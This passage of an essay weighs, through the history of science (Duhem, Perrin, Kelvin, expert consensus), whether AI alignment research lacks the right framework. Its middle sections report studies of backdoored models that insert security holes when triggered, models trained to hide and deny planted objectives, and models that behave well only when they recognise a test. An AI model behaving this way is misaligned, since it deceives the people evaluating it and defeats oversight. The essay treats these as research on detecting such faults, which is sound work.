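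One of his examples is a test of whether certain particle reactions obey mirror symmetry. Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich thought of the experiment over supper, rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and knew by four in the morning that the reactions do not obey it.

In 1994 the sociologist Randall Collins gave a different explanation. He argued that natural scientists inherit equipment and modify it to produce new phenomena. They gain more prestige from the next discovery than from arguing about the last one, so they stop arguing. Social scientists do plenty of empirical research, but they have no line of equipment that reliably produces new phenomena. Koch and Peterson describe a similar view, in which laboratories adopt each new tool to keep up with one another and so come to agree in practice.

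The history of continental drift supports Collins. Platt took the method of weighing several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who thought that a scientist with only one hypothesis grows as fond of it as a parent is of a child. American geologists prided themselves on Chamberlin's method and still rejected drift for forty years. Most of them changed their minds only after research ships recorded the magnetic stripes on the seafloor.

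Platt's advice is still useful once the equipment exists. Garwin's team already had the apparatus for the symmetry test and needed only the idea of running it. Collins's explanation is also limited, because it accounts for agreement rather than truth. Scientists who move on because the next discovery is more rewarding may leave a mistake uncorrected.

### What a failed prediction refutes

*Strong Inference* also includes an example of a theory that was rejected too early. Platt reported that one version of a new particle theory predicted a particle with a third of the usual electric charge. Experiments had not found it, so he concluded that "this branch must be rejected". Physicists now accept that such particles exist and call them quarks. Quarks are never found alone, so a search for single ones failed even though the theory was right.

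The French physicist Pierre Duhem had described this problem decades earlier. In *Physical Theory and Experiment* (Duhem, 1954), a translated extract from his main book, he argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself, because they need other theories to derive the prediction and read the instruments. When a prediction fails, at least one of the hypothesis and these other theories is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without dissecting them.

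Astronomers have had to guess whether an unexpected orbit meant that their theory was wrong or that they had missed a planet. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they looked for another planet but found none, because the error was in Newton's theory. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit.

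The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* distinguishes Duhem's claim from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's stronger claim that we can keep any statement if we change enough of the others. Duhem claimed only that a failed prediction is ambiguous. How ambiguous it is depends on how well scientists have tested their other assumptions. Suppose scientists think a theory is 50 percent likely to be true, and a prediction can't fail if the theory and the other assumptions are all true, but otherwise fails half the time. If they are 90 percent sure of the other assumptions, a failure lowers the theory's probability to 9 percent. If they are only 50 percent sure, it lowers the probability to 33 percent.

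### Why a test may not reveal a missing theory

Duhem also objected to decisive experiments because a physicist can never be sure of having listed every possible hypothesis. In his example, Newton's particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault found in 1850 that light is slower in water, and many physicists took this as proof that light is a wave. Duhem replied that physicists could probably have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble.

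The modern theory of photons also predicts that light travels more slowly in water, so Foucault's result gave physicists no evidence that they needed a new theory. They learned this from effects that the wave theory predicted badly, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal.

The table shows the difference with illustrative numbers. In the middle row, the result has a probability of 0.9 under A, 0.09 under B and 0.9 under the catch-all. In the last row, it has a probability of 0.01 under both A and B and 0.3 under the catch-all.

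| | A | B | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After a result that favours A over B | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| After a result that both A and B predict badly | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

The result in the middle row is decisive between A and B, but it also raises the probability that the correct theory is one nobody has proposed. More results like it would never raise the probability of A above two thirds. To do that, researchers would need a test for which A and the missing theory predict different results, which is hard to design before anyone has thought of the missing theory.

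### Four differences between the fields

Fields differ in how much a test costs, how long it takes, how precisely the theories predict its result, and whether the two sides agree beforehand on what the result would mean. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Field | Cost | Time | Sharpness | Agreement beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity, 1910s | Low | Weeks | High | High |
| Continental drift, 1960s | High | Years | High | Fairly high |
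| Psychology | Low | Weeks or months | Low | Low |
| AI methods since the first benchmarks | Low, later high | Days to months | Low | High about the score, low about its cause |
| Deep learning theory | Low | Hours or days | Mixed | Low |
| Alignment, on small models | Low | Hours or days | Low | Low |

Sharpness and agreement seem to matter more than cost and speed. Geophysicists needed ships and several years, while geneticists used fruit flies, which are cheap and breed in under two weeks, but both fields settled their main disputes. Psychologists can run experiments as cheaply as geneticists could and have run a great many, but they have few robust phenomena to explain, and their theories often predict only the direction of an effect. Extra studies help only if their errors are independent. If a questionnaire doesn't measure anxiety, sixty studies that use it repeat the same mistake.

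Alignment resembles psychology in this respect. Biderman and colleagues observe that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict, before training, what a model will do. The main exception is using scaling laws to predict a model's average error. By contrast, Darwin saw an orchid in 1862 with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found it more than forty years later. His prediction was specific, but alignment researchers may not be able to wait that long for a result.

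### Models with planted faults

Alignment researchers can get clearer tests by giving a model a fault on purpose. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described models they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training. If this training reliably removed hidden misbehaviour, the security holes should have disappeared, but they persisted, especially in the largest models. The result was close to decisive evidence against relying on standard safety training to remove a hidden fault, though it was not evidence that ordinary training produces such faults.

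Planted faults also let researchers measure a likelihood ratio that they would otherwise have to guess. Suppose a team builds 20 models with a hidden fault and 20 without, and its detector flags 18 of the faulty models and 2 of the sound ones. A flag is then nine times as probable for a faulty model as for a sound one. If one ordinary model in a hundred has such a fault, a flag raises the probability of a fault from 1 percent to about 8 percent. Duhem's problem also applies here, because the calculation assumes that accidental faults look like the ones researchers plant.

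### Automated researchers

When tests are quick and need few resources, an AI can run hundreds of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). It worked on ordinary open models with up to about 7 billion parameters and no planted faults.

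For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score that the other copies could see. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. The study disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and it forbade training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers.

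Anthropic, where the work was done, reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark Claude had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly every case, to Petri, a tool that uses one AI to provoke misbehaviour from another in conversation.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. Claude's best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people submitted one version of each idea and never saw a score, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers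 at the leading companies might have done better. Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85 percent for Claude and 20 percent for people, overstate the gap because the 20 percent is an average over six people's proposals. Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best of those proposals.

The study also shows how a test can become less informative. When Claude worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method closed 71 percent of the gap. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other. Even with several benchmarks, a higher score eventually stopped being much evidence of a better method. In Petri's tests for deception, a method from the middle of Claude's ranking did about as well as the top-ranked one.

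Most of Claude's ideas were not new. For sycophancy, 98 percent of its proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which extends a published technique. Starting from people's ideas didn't improve the results, and teams given five different ideas lost the extra variety within about 20 proposals.

AI judges rated the novelty of the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking at 39 and 42 out of 100, close to the 36 and 41 they gave the human ideas. Accepting only proposals that a judge found surprising raised the winners' ratings to 64 and 66. In Petri, the new method for power seeking did much better than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse.

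So people had probably overlooked some useful methods, and tests that need few resources make such methods easier to try. But a rating in the 60s on this scale means an unusual combination or a new component, and every proposal was a way of training a model to score better on known failures. The study is therefore very weak evidence about whether a whole framework is missing.

### What nobody can test yet

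Claude could work only on failures that somebody had already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that others may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. This method could not have helped with learned goals in 2005, for example.

Testing also becomes harder when a system is more capable than the people evaluating it. Researchers currently use stand-ins for this situation, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 for better ways to do this. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was nearly as capable as the model it helped train, and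 the test covered only misbehaviour that existing tools could detect. If evaluators can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the test will give the same result whether or not the training worked, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

A system that recognises tests causes the same problem. Suppose an aligned model passes every test, and a misaligned one passes only when it recognises the test. If the misaligned model recognises 90 percent of tests, evaluators need 44 passes in a row to go from even odds to 99 to 1 that the model is aligned. If it recognises 99 percent, they need 458, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough. A single failure would show that the model is misaligned. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise a test, but that doesn't show how many tests the model already recognised.

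Alignment researchers also disagree about how much today's models reveal about far more capable ones. One researcher might think a method is ten times as likely to succeed on today's models if it will also work on future systems than if it won't. Another might expect future systems to be so different that success today is equally likely either way. If both start at even odds that the method will work on future systems, two independent successes move the first researcher to 100 to 1 and leave the second at even odds.

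## When independent methods agree

A test can mislead researchers if it has a fault they don't know about, such as the model being able to detect the test. They can guard against this by checking the result with a method that has different faults. If a traveller weighs her suitcase twice on the same bathroom scale and gets 22 kilograms both times, she knows the scale is consistent, but it may still read too low. If the airport's scale also shows 22, the reading can be wrong only if both scales are off by the same amount. Geologists accepted continental drift for a similar reason, once magnetic, seismic and ocean-floor evidence agreed.

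### Avogadro's number

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a mole, which for water is about 18 grams. In the early twentieth century some leading scientists still doubted that molecules existed. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, answered them by measuring N in several ways.

For one of these he suspended equal grains of plant resin in water and counted them at different heights under a microscope. Gravity pulls the grains down and collisions with water molecules scatter them, so they thin out with height as the air does:

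(RT/N) ln(n₀/n) = φ(Δ − δ)gh

Here n₀ and n are the numbers of grains at the bottom and at height h, φ is a grain's volume, Δ and δ are the densities of resin and water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T the temperature. Perrin could measure everything except N. He compared his result with values from other phenomena, including these:

| Phenomenon | N (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
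| Thinning of grains with height | 7.05 |
| Distance that grains wander | 7.15 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Viscosity of gases | 6 |
| Charge on smoke particles | 6.4 |
| Charge of the alpha particles from radium | 6.2 |
| Rate of radium's decay | 7.05 |
| Helium produced by radium | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |

In 1913, Perrin published a list of thirteen methods for estimating Avogadro's number, with results between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³, according to *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*. If molecules didn't exist, there would be no reason for measurements of resin grains, smoke and radium to give nearly the same number. *100 years of Einstein's theory of Brownian motion* credits this agreement, rather than any one experiment, with silencing the critics of atomic theory.

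The agreement was better evidence that molecules exist than for Perrin's exact figure. He thought 7.05 was the most probable value. The modern value is 6.02, so three of his closest matches (7.05, 7.05 and 7.1) were all about 17 percent too high. Max Planck had got 6.1 from infrared radiation, but Perrin averaged this with Hendrik Lorentz's 7.7 and remarked that the result, 6.9, was close to the other values.

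Some of the methods also shared sources of error. All three radium values use Ernest Rutherford's count of 34 billion alpha particles per second from a gram of radium. Each is proportional to that count, so if he had counted 10 percent too few, all three would be 10 percent too low. Perrin claimed that knowing one result could not have influenced another, even unconsciously, and pointed out that a colleague had calculated the helium value only after Perrin published his own. Perrin's published value could still have influenced the colleague, although the helium value could not have influenced Perrin.

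### What correlated methods are worth

When two methods both support a hypothesis H, we can multiply their likelihood ratios only if their errors are independent given H:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

If we knew that H was true, learning that one method had given the wrong answer would not change our estimate of how likely the other was to have done so. The same must hold if the rival hypothesis is true.

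If the errors are correlated, the methods are worth less than their number suggests. Suppose n methods are equally accurate and the correlation between any two methods' errors is r, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent methods:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation | Two methods | Five methods | Twenty methods | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
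| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between methods, five methods provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more methods can never raise that number above two. Suppose H starts at 50 percent and each method favours it by 3 to 1. Five independent methods would together favour H by 243 to 1, raising its probability to 99.6 percent. If the five are equivalent to only 1.7 independent methods, they favour H by roughly 6 to 1, which raises its probability to 86 percent.

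Researchers can't tell from agreement alone how correlated the methods' errors are. Methods with the same bias agree more closely than methods with unrelated errors, so very close agreement may be a sign of shared bias. To estimate the correlation, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer.

### The ages of the Earth and the Sun

In the nineteenth century, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made two calculations that agreed with each other and were both badly wrong. He assumed that the Earth began molten and had been losing heat by conduction since it solidified. The cooled outer layer thickens with time, so the temperature rises less steeply with depth in an older planet. He used measurements of that rise, about 36°C per kilometre, to calculate that the Earth was between 24 and 400 million years old. He also calculated that gravity had released enough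 energy when the Sun formed for at most 100 million years of sunshine.

The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter think this agreement strengthened Kelvin's confidence (American Scientist, 2007). He later lowered his estimate of the Earth's age to about 20 million years, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

Kelvin's main error about the Earth was to assume that heat leaves its interior only by conduction, as Stevenson (2010) says in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*. The popular explanation, that Kelvin didn't know about nuclear energy, accounts for his error about the Sun, which runs on nuclear fusion, but not for his error about the Earth. Conduction would draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years, so radioactive heat from deeper down would hardly have changed his answer.

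Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895 that an interior able to flow beneath a solid lid 50 kilometres thick would keep carrying heat up to the lid. The same temperature measurements would then be consistent with an Earth 2 or 3 billion years old. Kelvin wasn't persuaded, because studies of tides in the solid Earth had shown that its outer 1,500 kilometres were as rigid as steel. Yet he liked to demonstrate that bullets sink over a year through shoemaker's wax, which seems solid from day to day. He used the wax as a model of the light-carrying ether and didn't apply the idea to rock.

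The two calculations failed for different reasons, but their errors were related. Kelvin used both to estimate how long a store of heat would last, and each time he left out a process that would make it last longer. Nobody had conceived of fusion at the time, so he could not have checked for it. The agreement was also weaker than it sounds, because one result was a wide range and the other only an upper limit.

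Kelvin used the same kind of argument to estimate the size of atoms. In an 1883 lecture described by Merz (1906), he made four estimates, from the behaviour of light, electricity, liquids in narrow tubes, and gases. These agreed too, and they were roughly right. A physicist in 1890 could not have told from the agreement alone which of Kelvin's results would last. A better clue was that geologists, who worked from rocks rather than heat, thought the Earth was much older than Kelvin did, though their own estimates were often as wrong as his.

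### What agreement says about missing theories

When several methods agree, unrelated errors are an unlikely explanation, but a shared omission could still explain the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that three methods give the same answer. If the answer is right, each method had an 80 percent chance of giving it. If it is wrong and the methods' errors are unrelated, each had a 10 percent chance. If they share an omission that leads them all to this wrong answer, each again had an 80 percent chance, so their agreement doesn't help distinguish this case from the one where the answer is right.

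| Possibility | Before | After three methods agree |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | 50% | 83% |
| It is wrong because of a shared omission | 10% | 17% |
| It is wrong and the errors are unrelated | 40% | 0.1% |

The probability of a shared omission has risen. Adding more methods with the same omission would never raise the first row above 83 percent. Only a method without the omission could do that, and it's impossible to be sure which methods avoid an omission that nobody has thought of.

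The catch-all also includes theories that would keep the answer but explain it differently. Perrin noted that if two formulas both give Avogadro's number, N, we can set them equal and eliminate N. This leaves a relation between things we can measure, such as the decay of radium and the motion of resin grains, and any later theory has to account for it. Quantum mechanics later gave physicists a different picture of the atom, but they still needed Avogadro's number. Agreement between methods is therefore a good reason to expect a result to last, but it does little to show that the list of theories is complete.

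### Three ways to examine a model

Alignment researchers can look for a hidden fault in a model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings (interpretability), or searching its training data. The table gives a rough judgement of which errors affect each method.

| Source of error | Behavioural testing | Interpretability | Training-data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the test | Yes | Often | No |
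| Several explanations fit the evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The fault came from rewards, not from text | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody thought to look for this fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Interpretability researchers can also be misled when a model recognises a test, because they often record its internal activity while it answers test questions. If it behaves well there, the activity behind the bad behaviour may never appear. Searching the training data avoids this problem because it doesn't require running the model. But none of the three methods reliably protects against a kind of fault that nobody has thought of yet, as was the case with learned goals in 2005.

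### Dead salmon

Interpretability has a further problem, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares to a famous mistake in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

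The paper does something similar with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe of its activity predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probe can do this because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar results for sparse autoencoders, circuits and other methods, all of which can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

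Correcting for the number of tests would have fixed the salmon study, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a more basic problem. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, for instance when two sets of components can each produce the same behaviour alone. Behavioural tests have this problem too, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same answers. Two methods may therefore agree on an explanation when others fit equally well.

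The recommended check is to run the same analysis on a comparable network with random weights. A trained network would outscore 20 random ones by luck 1 time in 21, or just under 5 percent of the time. Researchers could test agreement between methods in the same way. If two methods also agree about random networks, their agreement about a trained one is weak evidence. But several explanations could pass this check by fitting the trained network better than a random one.

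### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can compare methods against a known answer by planting a fault in a model. In the blind audit that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in March 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams found it, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

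The successful teams examined the same model and could each combine several methods, so their results are not three independent confirmations. Marks and colleagues had also taught the model about the scoring errors through invented documents. A search of the training data could find those documents, but there may be no such documents to find when a fault arises by accident.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding hidden behaviours in 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and had been further trained to deny it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. It found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, in which a second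 AI writes many passages of raw text for the model to continue.

Some faults could be found with several methods. Through conversation, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. That rose to 8 runs with sparse autoencoders, 14 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, and 15 with the text-continuation tool. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No interpretability tool helped to find it, but the investigator found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's side of conversations.

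These differences suggest that the tools' errors are partly independent. But all the tools did badly on the models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised in further training for confessing. The average success rate on those models was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. The correlation between the tools' errors therefore depends on how the fault got into the model, which auditors of an ordinary model wouldn't know.

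The investigator was another source of shared errors, because when one investigator interprets all the evidence, its blind spots affect every method. One model faked solutions to programming problems. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Another model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. A behavioural tool described exactly that, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

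Sheshadri and colleagues used one main base model. They did not test any training-data tool, so their results don't show how such a tool's errors relate to those of the other methods. Every model they audited had a planted behaviour, so the results also don't show how often a tool would report a fault in a sound model.

A developer deciding whether to release a model will often rely on several methods that all found nothing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden fault, and each of three methods would find it 22 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Three clear results lower the probability of a fault to 32 percent if the methods' errors are independent, but only to 44 percent if they always miss the same faults. With methods that find 58 percent of faults, the figures are 7 and 30 percent.

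## Which signs of maturity would lower the estimate for alignment

A marker of maturity is an observable feature of a field that seems to go with lasting theories, such as agreement between independent methods. Finding one in alignment could lower the probability that the field lacks the right framework, but we first need a starting estimate, which depends partly on whether young sciences are the right comparison.

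### A young science or an engineering project

Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic. They point out that readers often need to know who wrote a paper, and which school the writer belongs to, to tell what it contributes. In a settled field such as complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, most papers prove one of a few familiar kinds of result. *Disagreements about Alignment* suggests that because researchers disagree about foundations, they may not agree on which agendas could work at all. It recommends deliberately building consensus, for instance by stating each framework's assumptions and inviting critics to attack them.

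Some researchers who accept this description warn against forcing the field into a single paradigm. If everyone worked on one basic concept, such as agency, it might take decades to produce anything usable. Adopting one definition of the problem could let researchers start on solutions sooner, but they might be solving the wrong problem. Agreeing on a paradigm would also not lower the probability that the right framework is missing, since the field would have learned nothing new.

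Other researchers think a complex engineering project such as Apollo is a better comparison. Scientists in a young field may disagree about what counts as an explanation, but alignment researchers mostly agree that they want an AI that is good for people and disagree about how to get one. AI agents may also be too complicated to follow a few elegant laws, in which case most of the work will be in the details, as in biology.

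*Paradigms and theory choice in AI* makes the related point that paradigms in design can coexist more easily than paradigms in science. Cars and locomotives, for example, rely on similar scientific principles, and engineers can build both. If several alignment frameworks would work, it is less likely that all of them are missing. If each has an independent 40 percent chance of being missing, the chance that all are missing is 16 percent with two workable frameworks and 6 percent with three. But whatever kept researchers from thinking of one might also have kept them from thinking of the others, in which case the chance could stay close to 40 percent.

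Apollo's engineers also knew which equations described a spacecraft's motion, because physicists had known Newton's mechanics for more than 270 years by the time they began in 1961. Nobody has equations of that kind for what a trained network will do in a new situation. The engineers could fly a rocket without a crew, watch it fail and build a better one, but people may not get a second try with a very capable AI.

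The engineering comparison seems right about the goal but too optimistic about the knowledge available. Giving the other fields' records half weight is a reasonable compromise between full weight, which fits the view that alignment is simply a young science, and no weight, which fits the view that it is engineering and should be judged on its own record.

### The combined record

The table counts successor theories by whether anyone had proposed them while the old theory was still dominant. The last column counts theories that researchers dropped without a clear successor, most of which gradually fell out of use.

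| Field | Broad approach: known rival | Broad approach: unconceived | Worked-out theory: known rival | Worked-out theory: unconceived | No clear successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Continental drift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Psychology | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deep learning theory | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment, low reading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
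| Alignment, high reading | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

New kinds of AI arguably caused two of the changes counted in the high reading. Leaving those two out would shift the estimates given below by less than five percentage points.

To turn these counts into a probability, we apply the same flat prior as before, then multiply by the chance that the leading framework is wrong, set here at 80 percent for illustration. For worked-out frameworks on the low reading, with the other fields at half weight, alignment has one unconceived successor in one case, and the other fields have six in twelve, which count as three in six. The total is four in seven, which becomes a share of 5/9, or 0.56, under the flat prior. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 44 percent. Each range in the next table runs between the two readings of alignment's record.

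| Weight on the other fields | Right broad approach is missing | Right worked-out framework is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4–6% | 38–43% |
| Half | 6–9% | 37–44% |
| None | 11–27% | 34–53% |

The weight given to the prior hardly affects the estimate for worked-out frameworks, because alignment's record resembles those of the other young sciences. It matters more for broad approaches, mainly because alignment's own record is so short that the prior outweighs it.

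Disputed classifications have a larger effect. At half weight, counting all the doubtful successors among worked-out frameworks as unconceived raises the range to 52–58 percent, and counting them all as known rivals lowers it to 25–27 percent. For broad approaches, counting the two doubtful cases from heredity as unconceived raises the range to 13–19 percent. Adding learned goals as another unconceived successor raises it to 18–25 percent. The 80 percent chance that the leading framework is wrong is also a guess. If it were 60 percent, the half-weight range for worked-out frameworks would fall to 28–33 percent.

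Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* tentatively defends the view that one scientist may rationally be more optimistic than another when the evidence can't settle how likely it is that they have missed a theory. The spread in estimates is unsurprising on this view, which seems right within limits, but a funder still needs estimates to divide a budget. About 40 percent for a worked-out framework and 8 percent for a broad approach are reasonable starting points.

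### Model solutions and successful predictions

Kuhn's marker of maturity was a shared model solution, such as Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar. Morgan's group gave geneticists another with its gene maps. But a shared achievement can also help a mistake persist. Hayford and Bowie's success with isostasy, for example, gave American geologists a reason to reject continental drift.

Training on human feedback is alignment's nearest equivalent, but it has not convinced researchers who expect models to acquire their own goals. A more convincing achievement would use methods favoured by only one school to solve a problem that several schools had agreed in advance was important.

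Successful predictions are harder to achieve. In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Alai tries to work out how strongly one supports a theory. Astronomers who used Newton's theory to predict Neptune's position were wrong by about 1 degree. A random guess would come that close about 2 times in 360, so Alai puts the chance that they were relying on false hypotheses at 1 in 180.

That calculation treats the chance of a lucky guess as the chance that the theory is false. The two are about equal only if the theory had roughly even odds of being true beforehand. If Newton's theory had started at 1 in 1,000, the same success would have raised its probability to only 15 percent.

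Alai also accepts that a successful prediction may support only part of a theory. Someone who believes that all swans are white will correctly predict that the next swan she sees in Urbino will be white, even though Australia has black swans. Newton's theory was wrong in a similar way. It correctly predicted Neptune's position but failed for Mercury, and the theory that replaced it predicts the same position for Neptune. So the Neptune prediction was good evidence that much of Newton's theory would survive, but poor evidence that no better theory remained to be found.

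Precise predictions came before the lasting theories in both heredity (Bridges's extra chromosome) and geology (the movement along Wilson's transform faults). In alignment, Wiener warned about badly specified goals in 1960, and METR's tests later confirmed the warning. But Wiener predicted a kind of behaviour without saying which systems would show it or how often, so his success fits many different frameworks.

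### Tests, agreement and a stable core

Decisive tests also preceded the lasting theories in heredity and geology, and psychologists have had few. They mainly help researchers choose between known rival theories, as Foucault's measurement of the speed of light did. Alignment researchers can now run fairly sharp tests on models with planted faults, but they disagree about what the results imply for more capable systems.

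Agreement between independent methods supported the existence of molecules, but it also supported Kelvin's wrong estimates of the ages of the Earth and the Sun. Audits of AI models don't yet provide much agreement of this kind, since all of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools did badly on some of the same models.

Another possible sign of maturity is that a theory's core survives several changes around it. Mendel's factors survived when geneticists placed them on chromosomes, and again when biologists found that they were made of DNA, and each change brought new and direct evidence for them. The belief that continents stay fixed survived when geologists gave up the theory of a shrinking Earth, but it was false. American geologists kept it without any comparable new evidence, and had to invent vanished strips of land to do so. Survival is therefore a useful sign only when the core gains support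 from each change.

The ideas that have survived in alignment are mostly descriptions of problems, such as specification gaming. No proposed solution has yet lasted through a change of framework with new evidence behind it. Ruhmkorff thinks that long stability would be evidence that no theories are missing if scientists had tried hard to find alternatives throughout. But he expects that evidence to take generations, and alignment researchers may need an answer much sooner.

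### When nearly every expert agrees

Most people can't judge the evidence for a theory themselves, so they look at what experts believe. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. Vickers says no claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned.

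The conditions exclude some well-known mistakes. Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, cites the fierce opposition to continental drift as a view that science has overturned. That view would have failed the test of international agreement, because it was strongest in the United States, while Holmes and others elsewhere supported drift. The belief that genes are made of protein is harder to exclude, because most biologists held it. But Morgan said in 1934 that geneticists didn't know what genes were made of, so they probably wouldn't have called the protein theory a fact.

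Alai reports Vickers's claim that whenever scientists later rejected a widely accepted view, at least about 6 percent of specialists had still been disputing it. But nobody polled specialists in 1890, so historians have to infer how many dissented from what people published. They also have to decide who counted as a specialist, and a small change in that decision could move a case above or below 95 percent agreement.

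Vickers argues that scientific agreement is reliable because scientists win prestige by criticising one another, so any reasonable doubt would find supporters. He also grants that scientists may join a bandwagon, and according to Alai he finally relies on the historical record rather than a full explanation. Alai thinks this is not enough, because if experts could reach 95 percent agreement through social pressure, the rule's past success would be a poor guide to its future. We therefore need to know that evidence produced the agreement.

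In geology, evidence did produce consensus. Writing on Oxford University Press's blog, Vickers gives continental drift as an obvious example of an established fact, but geologists agreed on it only after they had seen the magnetic stripes and earthquake records. Consensus is therefore a late sign of maturity, and it adds little for someone who already knows the evidence that persuaded the experts.

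Agreement among scientists is also hard to measure. Coda Story describes a pilot for Vickers's plan to survey scientists around the world. The question led respondents to argue about whether colour is a property of grass or only of the light that people perceive, so the answers were almost worthless as a measure of agreement. Even with a clear question, a pollster would need 59 randomly sampled experts to all agree before being 95 percent confident that support exceeded 95 percent.

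Alignment researchers might come close to such agreement on a narrow claim, such as that training can produce models that game their specifications, but they are far from agreeing on which framework is right. Vickers's rule gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition, so this disagreement doesn't show that all the current frameworks are wrong. The community is also small, and a few companies employ many of its members, so even unanimous agreement might not meet the diversity condition.

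### Reading agreement from citations

Citations offer a way to measure agreement without asking anyone. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman looked at how sharply a literature divides into groups of papers that mostly cite each other. The usual measure of this is modularity:

Q = sum over all groups of (e − a²)

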